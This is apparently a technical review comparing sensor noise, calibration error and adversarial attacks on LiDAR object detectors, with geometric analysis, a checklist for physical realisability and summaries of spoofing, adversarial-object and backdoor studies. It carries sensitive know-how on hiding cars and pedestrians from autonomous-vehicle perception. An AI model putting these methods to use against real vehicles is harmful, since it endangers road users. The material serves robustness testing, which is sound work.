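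An attacker can do some damage without access to the model. In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) point out that an attacker may not have gradients, and that a successful attack may reflect a strong algorithm rather than a weak detector. They moved, added or removed points on the assumption that the outer points matter most because they define an object's outline. All six detectors they tested withstood random shifts, but none withstood the more directed changes. The assumption may not hold for every kind of change, since in the July 2026 evaluation removing points from the inner part of the box did more damage than removing those near its edge.

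Apart from LiDAttack, which also has a physical version, these attacks assume that the attacker can edit the point cloud directly. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) uses a narrower threat model, in which the attacker can only remove points or shift them along their laser rays within a limited wedge of the scene. The paper calls this a black-box attack, but it uses gradients to map the sensitive regions, so the label is accurate only if those gradients come from a model other than the target.

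## Comparing random error, calibration error and attack at equal size

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PointPillars lost most of its mAP only under shifts computed from its own gradients. Shifts computed from other models had the same size limit, so the harm came from the direction of the shifts. Range noise and calibration error also differ from an attack mainly in direction when all three move points equally far. For a linear model, simple geometry gives the attacker's gain from choosing the direction.

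### Why random shifts mostly cancel

Suppose a detector's score for a car is a linear function of the point coordinates:

score = w · x + b

Here x lists all d coordinates, w holds one weight for each coordinate, and b is a constant. The detector reports the car when the score is above zero.

The most efficient attack moves x directly against w. A displacement of total length R in that direction lowers the score by R · |w|, so the shortest displacement that loses the car has length

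r* = score / |w|

A random displacement of length R in direction v, where v has length 1, changes the score by R · (w · v). Only the part of v that lies along w counts. The squares of v's components along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random direction favours no axis, so each square averages 1/d. The component along w is therefore typically 1/√d, and the score typically changes by R · |w| / √d. To match the attack, a random displacement must be √d times as long:

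r_random ≈ √d · r*

The effects of a random displacement mostly cancel out, because some points move in directions that raise the score and others move in directions that lower it. Even when a random displacement is √d times as long as the attack, it raises the score half the time and lowers it enough for the detector to miss the car only about one time in six.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) established this kind of relation for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to other classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the classifier's answer changes.

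### The worst of a few directions

A calibration error lies between noise and attack, because it can move the points only in combinations of six directions. The 2016 paper covers a similar case. It picks m random directions and looks for the most damaging displacement that combines them. The squares of m components of v average m/d in total, so the best combination captures a share √(m/d) of the attack's effect, and the displacement must have length

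r_m ≈ √(d/m) · r*

This formula describes random noise when m = 1 and an unrestricted attack when m = d. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a displacement only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. For m between a hundredth and a quarter of d, the displacement needed averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. This ratio varied more between individual images, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34.

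They also tried partly random directions, made from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Even with 228 times fewer directions than pixels, they found a barely visible combination that changed the classifier's answer. These directions are closer to those of calibration error, which are also structured. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis of random noise to sparse, rounded and correlated errors. Correlated errors resemble the offsets that all points from one laser share.

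### An example with 1,000 points

A car and its immediate surroundings might contribute 1,000 points, or 3,000 coordinates. The factor for random noise is then √3,000, or about 55. For the worst combination of six calibration parameters, it is √(3,000/6), or about 22, if those six directions are unrelated to the model's weights. The table assumes that an attack needs to move each point by 3 mm, an illustrative figure that was not measured on any detector.

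| Displacement | Factor | Shift needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction for every point | 1 | 3 mm |
| Worst combination of six unrelated directions | 22 | 6.7 cm |
| Random direction for every point | 55 | 16 cm |

The factor of 22 depends heavily on chance because six is a small number. In 90% of cases it would lie between 15 and 43, corresponding to shifts of about 5 to 13 cm. If noise and attack can both move points only along the laser rays, each point has one coordinate to change, and the factor for noise falls from 55 to 32.

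Random noise of 2 cm per point would practically never make the detector miss this car. The noise's typical effect (one standard deviation) is an eighth of what is needed to cause a miss, and a Gaussian variable almost never exceeds eight standard deviations. An attack, however, would succeed by moving the points less than a sixth as far. A detector can therefore pass every noise test that a tester has time to run and still be easy to attack.

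### What failures in noise reveal about attacks

The reverse inference is more reliable. If noise does cause failures, an attack can probably succeed with much smaller shifts. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the error rate in noise to predict the distance to the nearest error. For a linear model,

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

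where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate, μ is the share of noisy inputs that cause an error, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at 2.33σ. In their example, an image has 3,072 inputs and σ is 0.1. Typical noise then has a total length of 5.54, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away, 24 times closer.

They compared this prediction with the nearest errors that PGD could find for several image classifiers. Most results were close to the prediction, but individual images could differ a lot. For one photograph, the formula gave a distance of 0.246, but an attack that could produce any wrong answer succeeded at 0.024. An exception was a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, which had become more robust to small attacks but no more robust to noise.

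Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for any model, including one with discontinuous output. If a share μ < ½ of the noisy versions of an input cause an error, at least half of the noisy versions lie within a distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) from an error.

Suppose Gaussian noise with a typical shift of 2 cm per point makes a detector lose a particular car in 1% of draws, and the noise affects 1,000 points. The standard deviation on each coordinate is 1.15 cm, so by the theorem, half of the noisy scans are within 2.7 cm of a failure. This 2.7 cm is the total length of the displacement over all 1,000 points, equivalent to a typical shift of only 0.85 mm per point. The theorem doesn't show how to find the displacement, and a few points might have to move much further than the rest. But a detector that fails even occasionally in realistic noise is almost certainly vulnerable to a very small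 change.

To use this result, a tester needs many noise draws on the same scan. Pham and colleagues generated only one version of each KITTI scan for each perturbation in SORBET, so a 5% change in detections could mean either that every car fails in 5% of draws or that 5% of cars fail in nearly all draws. These two cases have very different implications for an attacker.

### Where real detectors differ from the example

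The linear example extrapolates from 3 mm to 16 cm. If a detector's voxels are 5 cm wide, a 3 mm shift leaves most points in their voxels, while a 16 cm shift moves most of them out. Averaging the points in a voxel doesn't by itself change the factor of 55, because an average is a linear function of the coordinates, but the sudden changes at voxel boundaries break the assumption of linearity. The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues requires a smooth decision boundary. With six directions out of 3,000, an 80% guarantee requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 18,000 times the distance to it.

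Points also differ in influence. If the budget limits the shift of each point separately, the factor for random noise becomes

√3 · Σ|gᵢ| / √(Σ|gᵢ|²)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the score at point i. With 1,000 equally influential points this again gives 55. If only 100 of them affect the score, it falls to 17, because the attacker can no longer gain anything by moving the other 900.

The weakest assumption is that the calibration directions are unrelated to the model's weights. A small rotation θ and translation t move a point p by θ × p + t, where × is the cross product. The resulting change in the score is approximately

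t · Σgᵢ + θ · Σ(pᵢ × gᵢ)

A calibration error has little effect if the gradients of neighbouring points have opposite directions, because they cancel in both sums, but gradients that point in the same direction add up.

For example, suppose the model's output is the average sideways position of a car's points. The worst change moves every point sideways by the same amount, which is what a sideways mounting error does. The factor is then 1 instead of 22, so the calibration error is as harmful as the attack. If the output depends only on the distances between points, a rigid transform has no effect, and the factor is infinite.

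A detector has to recognise a car's shape and also locate it. Calibration error moves the car's points together and largely preserves their shape, so it should displace boxes more readily than it makes the detector miss cars. SORBET's results for PointPillars and PointRCNN fit this, since Gaussian shifts in a common direction misplaced more boxes than independent shifts did but changed slightly fewer detections.

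The effects of the six parameters also overlap. For a single car 50 m ahead, a small yaw error looks almost the same as a sideways translation, and a small pitch error looks like a vertical translation. Within realistic limits, the six parameters can shift that car's points in little more than three distinct ways. With three unrelated directions, the factor would be 32.

### Differences that size does not capture

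Even when the three errors move points equally far and do equal damage to one sweep, they create different risks.

| | Range noise | Calibration error | Gradient-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence between points | Mostly independent, partly shared by points from one laser or surface | One rigid transform moves all points | The attacker coordinates the points |
| Persistence | The random part changes in every sweep | Constant or slowly drifting, apart from vibration | Lasts while the attacker can keep producing it |
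| Knowledge of the model | None | None | Gradients of the detector or of a similar one |
| Likelihood | Present in every sweep, but rarely in a harmful direction | Small errors are common, and large ones may follow an impact or repair | Depends on the attacker's means and motives |

If independent noise hides a car in 5% of sweeps, it hides it in three successive sweeps about once in 8,000. A calibration error that hides the car in one sweep will probably hide it in the next too. That persistence also makes the error easier to correct. Xia and colleagues combine their estimates of misalignment over five seconds, after discarding those with an uncertainty above 0.3°. Averaging works for a constant misalignment, such as one caused by a bent bracket, but it would miss a vibration that changes direction many times in those five seconds.

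Sensor statistics can give the probability of noise and, with enough maintenance records, of calibration error. They can't give the probability of an attack.

The errors can also combine. If the typical effect of noise is a third of the margin for losing a car, the linear model loses the car in 0.13% of sweeps. Adding a calibration error that uses up half of that margin raises the rate to 6.7%, about fifty times as high. Pham and colleagues applied one perturbation at a time and left combinations for future work.

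### A test with one budget

A fair comparison of the three errors uses the same detector, scans, points and score, and the same limit on how far each point can move. For instance, a tester could let each point on and around a car move at most 2 cm. Four tests within that limit show how much of the damage comes from the choice of direction in which the points move.

1. Move every point by 2 cm in a random direction, repeat this 1,000 times on each scan, and record how often the detector loses the car and how far its box moves.
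2. Take the most damaging of the 1,000 draws, and note whether the damage is still growing as the number of draws increases.
3. Search for the worst combination of roll, pitch, yaw and the three translations that moves none of these points by more than 2 cm. The two gradient sums above give a starting direction, and several random starts reduce the risk of missing a worse one. The labels stay fixed in the vehicle's coordinates.
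4. Run PGD with several random starts, and also try shifts computed on at least one other detector.

The tests should allow points to move in the same directions. If the random shifts stay on the laser rays, the attack should too. The calibration search then needs a separate comparison, because a rigid transform usually moves points off their rays.

The random tests are quick. Pham and colleagues measured 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per scan for PointPillars, so 1,000 random draws on one scan would take 20 to 30 seconds. If the detector finds the car in every draw, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but the test can't rule out rarer failures.

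In the linear example, if a typical random draw lowers the score by one unit, the worst of 1,000 draws lowers it by about 3.2, the worst of six unrelated calibration directions by 2.4, and the attack by 55. The worst of a million draws lowers it by only 4.9. So if the calibration search in the results does far more damage than the worst random draw, the detector is probably sensitive to the way calibration errors move points.

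If PGD does hardly more damage than the worst random draw, the attack may have failed, because gradients in voxel detectors can be misleading. Ford and colleagues suggest a related check for defences, which is to see whether they improve performance under Gaussian noise. The defences they tested that only hid gradients from attackers brought no such improvement.

Repeating the four tests at 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 cm shows how large the noise must be to do as much damage as a small attack. Dividing that noise size by the attack size gives a measured ratio to compare with the factor of 55.

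Comparing errors at equal size helps show how their direction matters, but it is not useful for estimating risk. A limit of 2 cm at 50 m allows a yaw error of only 0.023°, much less than the average of 0.11° that remained after calibration with LiREC-Net. The tester should therefore run a second comparison with each error at its realistic size. In both comparisons, the tester should also use sequences of sweeps and count how many times in a row the detector misses the same car.

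### What LiDAR studies have compared

Several LiDAR studies come close to making this comparison. In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari grade perturbations by how closely these follow the rule that an object's outer points matter most. They regard failure under perturbations based on such a simple rule as clearer evidence of a weak detector than failure under an optimised attack.

On KITTI, they altered either 25% or 50% of each detected object's points.

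| Level | Perturbation |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Random points move in random directions |
| 2 | Random points move towards the centre of the object's box |
| 3 | The outermost points move towards the centre |
| 4 | Points appear or disappear at random places in the box |
| 5 | Points appear or disappear in the outer part of the box |
| 6 | An optimised attack, which they did not run |

Level 1 had no significant effect on any detector. With half of the points altered, the detectors kept about 75% of their mAP at level 2 and less than half at level 5. With a quarter of the points altered, levels 4 and 5 were not consistently worse than level 3. Pedestrians were the most vulnerable class. The detectors' designs made no clear difference.

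Both the direction and the size of the shifts change from level 1 to level 2, so the difference between their results is not clear evidence that direction matters. At level 1, a point can move at most 1% of the box's diagonal, or about 4.6 cm for a car 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. At levels 2 and 3, points can move as far as the centre of the box, so a point on the rear bumper can move about 2 m. Moving points 4.6 cm towards the centre would have separated the effect of direction from that of distance.

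Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari note that a person can still recognise the altered objects, and conclude that a detector should too. That is a reasonable standard for recognition, but it doesn't make a 2 m shift comparable with sensor noise, and a detector's bounding box might need to change when half of a car's points move inwards. The levels work best as a set of increasingly severe tests that need no access to the model.

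Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2025), in *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness*, compare their attack with sensor error. They used a detector's gradients to train a small network, which then perturbs new scans without computing gradients again. Under this attack, SECOND lost 8% of its mAP on KITTI, and CenterPoint lost 24% on nuScenes. The average perturbation corresponded to 0.9–2.6 cm on KITTI and 0.5–1.4 cm on nuScenes at distances of 10 to 30 m, which they describe as within the sensors' margin of error.

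Individual shifts can be larger than the average, and the maximum on KITTI corresponded to 6–18 cm. The attack also changes the average position of the points in each voxel and, on KITTI, their brightness. Shifting four points by 1 cm in the same direction moves their average position by 1 cm, while independent errors of 1 cm would typically move it by 0.5 cm. So a perturbation of this kind can be the same size as sensor noise and still be very unlikely to occur as noise.

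Abraha and colleagues report no results for random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop in AP comes from the attack's choice of direction. That comparison would be especially useful for cars, whose AP on KITTI fell by only 0.16% on average under attack. In the earlier tests by Li and colleagues, random noise of up to 4 cm along the ray lowered AP for cars by about half a percentage point. The two studies used different detectors and perturbation limits, so these results do not show that noise is worse than the attack, but they show why a small loss under attack needs a random baseline.

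The detection attacks in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, by Gkillas and colleagues, move, remove or add points, but the toolkit lists no random version of any of them. SORBET includes independent and same-direction shifts under the same 2 cm limit, but no attack. The attack by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues starts from random shifts within its own budget. Running the detector once on that starting cloud, after limiting each point to the allowed distance, would provide a basic control with almost no extra computation.

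In localisation research, Zhang, Laconte and colleagues (2024), in *Prepared for the Worst*, attacked ICP, an algorithm that estimates a vehicle's position by aligning a LiDAR scan with a map. They searched for the largest possible position error and beat their baselines more than 88% of the time, though this rate does not measure how much larger the error became. They also used the attack to find places on a map where ICP is especially vulnerable.

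Comparing average noise with an optimised attack can also make attacks look more distinctive than they are. For example, Kårefjärds and colleagues added random errors to the camera transforms, which shows the effect of a typical miscalibration within the chosen range. A PGD attack on the same detector would show something close to the worst case. The two results would differ both because the attacker can change the input in more ways than a calibration error can and because the attack searches for damaging changes. Only a search over the calibration parameters for the most damaging error could separate these two effects.

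KITTI's detection benchmark consists of single scans, so it doesn't measure how long a car goes undetected. If noise and an attack each make a detector miss 10% of cars, they look equally dangerous. On the road, the noise might hide each car for a tenth of a second at a time, while a sustained attack might hide one car until the autonomous vehicle reaches it.

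## Deciding whether a geometry-only perturbation could occur in a real scan

Running PGD on a recorded scan shows that a small change to the points can make a detector fail, but not that a LiDAR on a road could produce the changed points. Several papers suggest that it could, because the shifts are about as small as the sensor's own errors. For geometry-only perturbations, which leave brightness values and camera images unchanged, the full argument has three premises.

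1. Detectors rely mainly on the positions of points.
2. Range noise and miscalibration already shift points by distances like those in an attack.
3. People can change the measured positions by acting on the scene or the sensor, without editing the data.
4. Therefore, geometry-only perturbations are physically realisable.

All three premises are partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because a chosen pattern of shifts may be unachievable even when the shifts are a plausible size.

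### Arguments from sensor error

Zhang and colleagues moved points by up to 10 cm in any direction in their attacks. They write that such examples remain "plausible" even without a malicious attacker because of LiDAR range error, weak reflections from dark objects, and bad weather. Abraha and colleagues similarly described their average perturbation as within the sensors' margin of error.

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari also start from the fact that LiDAR data are inherently noisy. They defend the large number of points they altered by noting that most of their scans had fewer than 6,000 altered points, a number that earlier spoofing research had found feasible. But they warn that an attacker would probably struggle to place laser points exactly where the code put them.

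Pham and colleagues cite successful attacks as evidence that slight natural fluctuations may disable a detector, but they also test random errors directly, so their results don't depend on that inference. Gkillas and colleagues aim to preserve the "geometric plausibility" of the scene, but the only limit they give for moved points is a maximum displacement per point.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) limits the attacker by what their equipment can do to the sensor, rather than by the size of the change. A size limit made sense for images, where it kept the change invisible to people, but according to the paper it is the wrong constraint for LiDAR because people don't look at point clouds.

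### Why a plausible size is not enough

The premise that these perturbations are about as small as real sensor errors is roughly true. Sensor documents list range errors of 2 to 5 cm, and the 0.11° error left after LiREC-Net calibration shifts a car 20 m away by about 4 cm. A 2 cm perturbation budget is within the documented range error, but a 10 cm budget is at least twice as large.

Range noise is unlikely to reproduce the pattern of an attack's changes. It moves each point along its laser ray, so it can never move points sideways. If the attack also moves points only along their rays, noise could in principle produce the same scan. But for a car 20 m ahead that returns 250 points, the chance of noise even moving every point in the right direction, toward or away from the sensor, is one in 2²⁵⁰, or about one in 10⁷⁵.

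That figure overstates the difficulty, because an attack can succeed with some points out of place. In the linear model, if all 250 points have equal influence, noise of the same size typically has about 6% (1/√250) of the attack's effect, and half the time it helps the detector.

A calibration error can't produce the pattern either, because it moves all the points together. With a yaw error of 0.11°, the shifts of two points 7 cm apart differ by only about 0.1 mm, whereas PGD can push them 5 cm in opposite directions.

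Dark paint and weather do remove points, as Zhang and colleagues say, but not specifically the points that matter most to a network. Their strongest removal attack removes 2,000 of a cloud's 100,000 points, enough to erase eight cars like the one in the example.

Sensor error produces shifts of this size, but that doesn't mean a computed scan has a realistic chance of occurring or that an attacker could produce it on purpose.

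### Positions, brightness and camera images

We can reasonably assume that LiDAR-only detectors rely mainly on point positions, since moving points was enough to remove most of PointPillars' accuracy. But a physical change to a surface rarely affects position alone. Zhang and colleagues do not consider brightness, and Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari give each added point the brightness of its nearest neighbour.

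The strength of the echo from a matt surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the beam and the surface normal. If somebody attaches a bump that rises 5 cm over 10 cm to a surface facing the sensor, the side of the bump tilts by 27° and its echo is 11% weaker. A shiny surface may reflect most of the light away from the sensor, leaving no point in the scan.

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure of many digital designs in real scans to this omission. They study backdoor attacks, in which someone alters training data so that the detector fails whenever a chosen trigger appears. The trigger must produce similar returns from many angles, so they coat it with titanium dioxide, which scatters light widely. Their attack differs from PGD, but an object built to reproduce a PGD pattern would face the same problem.

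Cameras give a vehicle a second source of evidence. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of changing geometry and appearance on two camera-LiDAR detectors, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction. They inserted a digital traffic cone into nuScenes recordings, 6.5 m ahead of the vehicle, and generated its camera image and LiDAR returns from the same 3D model. The table shows the average confidence of the best cone detection within 1 m of the true position. Cui and colleagues count the cone as hidden when this score is below 0.3.

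| Change to the cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Appearance | 0.368 | 0.028 |
| Geometry | 0.243 | 0.338 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |
| Both, but only the camera image replaced | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Both, but only the LiDAR returns replaced | 0.241 | 0.366 |

Geometry did more damage than appearance to BEVFusion, while the reverse was true for DeepInteraction. However, Cui and colleagues' search for a harmful shape was much weaker than their search for harmful colours, because they optimised the colours with gradients but chose the shape from twelve predefined deformations of at most 10 cm. When they adapted an older method that can move each coordinate of the cone's surface by up to 20 cm, geometry alone lowered DeepInteraction's score from 0.462 to 0.185, but BEVFusion's only from 0.473 to 0.472. Whether geometry or appearance does more damage therefore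 depends partly on how the attacker searches for a shape.

In the "geometry" row, the camera also sees the deformed cone, so the perturbation is not geometry-only. The last row comes closer because it combines the deformed cone's LiDAR returns with a camera image of the unaltered cone. This combination hid the cone from BEVFusion in 116 of 180 placements and from DeepInteraction in 51 of 181. A geometry-only perturbation can therefore defeat a fusion detector, but its success rate depends heavily on the detector.

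Building the deformed cone would not produce that combination of inputs, but interfering with the LiDAR might. Cui and colleagues used only rendered cones and leave fabrication and tests with real sensors to future work. They also draw the brightness of the cone's points from the same distribution at every distance, so the experiment leaves out most effects of material.

### What each physical method can control

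The premise that people can change measured positions without editing data is true, but each method allows only certain changes.

| Method | What the attacker chooses | What the attacker can't choose |
|---|---|---|
| Placing or attaching an object | The shape and material of one surface | Where the beams strike it |
| Sending laser pulses | The timing and strength of false echoes, usually within a limited sector | The directions of the sensor's rays |
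| Falsifying the vehicle's trajectory | Six pose values for each slice of a sweep | The shifts of individual points within a slice |

In a real scan, an attacker can't freely choose all three coordinates of every point. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) is an early paper to object that a LiDAR's beams have fixed angles, so the sensor may be unable to generate a given point cloud. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) likewise treats valid scans as a restricted subset of all point clouds, which leaves far fewer possible perturbations. Both papers design objects and simulate the resulting scans instead of moving points freely.

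### A checklist for a computed scan

A tester can judge a particular claim by checking the altered scan against seven constraints. In the formulas, r is the distance from the original point p to the sensor's position when it recorded p.

1. **Rays.** A displaced point must satisfy

   p′ = (1 + δ/r) · p

   where δ is the shift along the ray. This leaves one free number per point instead of three. A sideways shift of 5 cm at 20 m changes the beam angle by 0.14° and fails the test. If the attack's preferred directions are unrelated to the rays, this constraint halves its effect in the linear model for the same limit per point.

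2. **One return per ray.** In single-return mode, a ray yields at most one point, so

   points after the attack ≤ points before + rays that returned nothing

Zhang and colleagues add points by copying existing ones. A real sensor could report the added points only on rays that had no return, or in place of other returns.

3. **Occlusion.** An opaque object at distance r′ hides everything farther away on the same ray. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that inserts phantom vehicles into recorded scenes, discards a false point behind all the real returns and removes any real return behind a false point. A false point at 19.5 m thus replaces a return from a car at 20 m. This suits solid objects but may be too strict for lasers. A false pulse doesn't block the true echo, and a sensor that records the strongest echo could report a strong false one from behind the car.

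4. **Range steps.** A sensor that reports distance in steps of q returns

   reported range = q · round(r′/q)

If range is recorded in steps of 4 mm, a shift of 1 mm either disappears or becomes 4 mm. Converting points to a range image also rounds their positions. According to *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025), converting free 3D shifts into a range image can weaken an attack, so the paper's attack changes one range value per pixel instead.

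5. **Sparse sampling.** Neighbouring beams strike a surface facing the sensor at a spacing of

   s = r · Δθ

   where Δθ is the angle between beams in radians. With steps of 0.2° horizontally and 0.4° vertically, points on a car 20 m away are 7 cm apart in one direction and 14 cm in the other. A bump 3 cm square then has about a 9% chance of catching a beam.

6. **Persistence.** If a pattern works in a share a of sweeps, independently each time, it works in k successive sweeps with probability aᵏ. A pattern that works 80% of the time lasts ten sweeps in only 11% of cases. Detectors that merge sweeps also need a realistic history. When Cui and colleagues copied the cone's current returns into earlier sweeps, the attack on BEVFusion succeeded in 59% of placements. When they generated returns from the sensor's position in each sweep, it succeeded in 82%, so an unrealistic history can also make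 an attack look too weak.

7. **Viewing position.** An attacker who doesn't know exactly where the vehicle will be has to minimise the average score over its possible positions v:

   minimise E[score(scan from v)]

If the sensor is 10 cm to one side of its expected position, the direction to a target 20 m away changes by 0.29°. That is more than the 0.2° spacing between rays, so the planned shifts land on the wrong rays. In a test by Cui and colleagues, BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, gave an adversarially coloured cone a score of 0.07 at 6.5 m but 0.60 at 10 m.

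If a scan fails any of these checks, the tester should repeat the attack with the failed check as a constraint. Correcting the finished scan is quicker, but it may remove most of a perturbation that an attacker could have adapted to meet the constraint.

### The checklist applied to one car

Suppose a car 20 m ahead returns 250 LiDAR points, and an attacker uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to move each point 5 cm in a separately chosen direction. The attacker has chosen 750 numbers, three coordinates for each of the 250 points, and the detector no longer reports the car.

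Most of the points fail the ray test. One point has moved 3 cm away from the sensor and 4 cm upwards, and only the 3 cm could appear in a real scan. If the 5 cm shifts point in all directions equally, the average movement along the ray is 2.5 cm. Keeping only the movement along each ray retains about a third of the attack's effect in the linear model. Repeating the attack so that every point moves the full 5 cm along its ray retains about half, with 250 numbers for the attacker to choose.

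No points were added, so the scan passes the one-return test. Rounding the ranges to 4 mm steps changes little because the shifts are much larger.

Whether occlusion rules out the perturbation depends on how the attacker would produce it. About half of the points have moved away from the sensor, but attaching something to a car can only bring the measured surface closer. The attacker could instead use a panel that varies in thickness from 0 to 10 cm, which would reproduce the differences between the points' shifts but bring the surface 5 cm closer on average.

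The panel also has to work in the next sweep. If the gap between the vehicles closes at 10 m/s, the sensor takes that sweep from 19 m. A beam that struck the panel 90 cm from its centre then strikes it 4.5 cm closer to the centre, more than halfway to the neighbouring beam's previous position. The attacker therefore can't choose a separate thickness for each point. If each patch of uniform thickness is about 20 cm wide, about 70 fit on the back of the car.

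The formula for restricted attacks implies that going from 750 free numbers to 70 increases the necessary shift by a factor of √(750/70), or about 3.3, if the patches are unrelated to the model's weights. An attack that needed 3 mm per point would then need about 1 cm. The original scan could not occur, but a panel with a coarser pattern might still hide the car. The attacker would have to design the panel for many distances and viewing angles, and the panel would change the brightness of the returns and the camera image.

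An attacker with a laser doesn't need a panel but has to time each false echo. Shifting a point by 5 cm means changing the echo's timing by 0.33 nanoseconds. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* cites earlier spoofing research that measured position errors of about 10 cm within a sweep and 35 cm between sweeps. Errors that large would put many points on the wrong side of their original positions. Their effects on the detector would partly cancel if the errors were independent, but not if all the points shared the same error.

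### Attacks that follow the rays

Some researchers build the sensor's constraints into the attack. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs* (2022), Yang, Cheng and colleagues added false points at fixed angles and used gradients to adjust only their distance from the sensor. They assumed a white-box attacker who could inject fewer than 100 points within a 10° sector. To hide an object, they placed the false points in the space above it so that they wouldn't block its real returns.

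Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 KITTI objects from each class. It hid 95% of objects from PointPillars and 50% from SECOND, a gap they attribute to PointPillars' vertical columns. The attack also created false objects 10 m ahead in 31% of attempts on PointPillars and 72% on SECOND. For cars alone, the rate on SECOND was only 18%.

However, their constraint is incomplete. It prevents two false points from sharing a ray, but the published algorithm adds the false points to the original scan without deleting real returns on the same rays. If a ray above the car would have reached a wall, the simulated scan contains two returns where the sensor would report one. Rays that point at the sky are unaffected because they have no real return.

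You, Hau and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial 3D Virtual Patches using Integrated Gradients*, moved existing points along their rays instead, which keeps the number of points the same. They allowed shifts of up to 2 m in either direction, in steps of 1 m, and concentrated them in parts of the car they called virtual patches. Of four patches designed by hand, an X-shaped one worked best. With 400 points moved, PointPillars missed 91.67% of cars within 10 m. In their threat model, they give 1 to 200 points as an example of what an attacker can control, so that result assumes a stronger attacker. They report that patches based on a map of the parts of a car that most influence detection were at least 15% more effective than the hand-designed ones.

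In a study by You et al., moving a single point in a hand-designed patch appeared to hide 3% of cars. The targets came from KITTI's labels rather than from PointPillars' detections, so the 3% may include cars that the detector had already missed.

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (June 2026), by three of the same researchers, extends this approach to frustums, which here are 1°-wide wedges of the scan. It again uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each point contributes to a detection, and combines the results from many scenes into one map for each class. The attack then shifts or removes all the points in the wedges marked as most important on the map.

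The main test targeted cars 5 to 8 m ahead and compared the attack with digital versions of two earlier physical attacks, HFR and PRA. The table shows the percentage of targeted objects that disappeared.

| Target | Wedges altered | New attack | HFR | PRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, nuScenes | 20 | 96.55 | 78.29 | 73.47 |
| Pedestrians, KITTI | 3 | 97.00 | 74.25 | 73.61 |

The new attack matched the earlier ones with half as many wedges on nuScenes and a quarter fewer on KITTI. Once it had selected the wedges, shifting the points worked about as well as removing them, so the attack depends less than PGD on a precise pattern. The final attack follows the ray constraint, but the maps don't, because the calculation moved points relative to a corner of the region around the object rather than relative to the sensor.

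These wedges cover much of the target. At 6.5 m, the back of a car 1.8 m wide spans about 16°, so 20 wedges can cover all of it, although a car seen from the side spans more. Three wedges can cover a pedestrian 60 cm wide beyond about 11.5 m. The paper also reports that five wedges hid 94.5% of cars at about 25 m and concludes that distant objects are easier to attack. At that distance, the back of a car spans about 4°, so the attack can alter every return from it.

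The attacks that best match the sensor's geometry are much larger than sensor noise. They shift points by up to 2 m or alter most of an object's returns, while centimetre-sized attacks usually don't keep points on the laser's rays. Evidence that some attacks are small and others are realisable doesn't show that a single attack can be both.

The frustum attack also tolerates poor aim in simulation. At 5 to 8 m, it still hid more than 98% of cars with a position error of 10 cm (an aiming error of about 1°) and more than 94% with an error of 35 cm (up to 4°). In another test, the researchers reduced the share of points the attacker could remove, using rates from earlier experiments at different driving speeds. At 50 km/h, choosing the most important wedges raised the success rate against pedestrians from 67.38% to 92.70%. Both tests apply hardware measurements to recorded scans, so they don't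 show that a spoofer could hit the chosen wedges on a moving vehicle.

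## What physical experiments have shown

Researchers have tried to change the geometry a LiDAR measures by shaping objects, falsifying the vehicle's trajectory, interfering with the laser pulses and covering the sensor's window. Some of these attacks have worked on real sensors. None of the hardware tests reproduced the kind of perturbation PGD computes, which moves each point a few centimetres in its own direction. The shaped objects were tens of centimetres across, and the laser attacks added or removed hundreds or thousands of points.

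### Printed objects

The LiDAR measures the surface of an adversarial object correctly, and the error occurs in the detector. The closest everyday equivalent is unusual cargo, such as a sofa on a roof rack. A real object passes most of the realisability checks automatically, because each of its points in the scan comes from a beam that struck it.

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* introduced a way to design adversarial shapes with gradients. The method starts with a simple shape such as a cube, simulates where the laser beams would strike it, and calculates how moving each corner of its surface mesh would change the detector's confidence. Apollo counts the points in each cell of a grid, which blocks the gradient, so the researchers replaced the counts with a smooth approximation during the search. They also penalized uneven changes to keep the surface smooth.

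The researchers first inserted simulated objects into a recorded road scene. Apollo missed a 50 cm object in 32 of 45 placements and a 75 cm object in 23 of 45. When the objects were designed by a search that didn't use gradients, Apollo missed the 50 cm object in 28 placements and the 75 cm object in 16.

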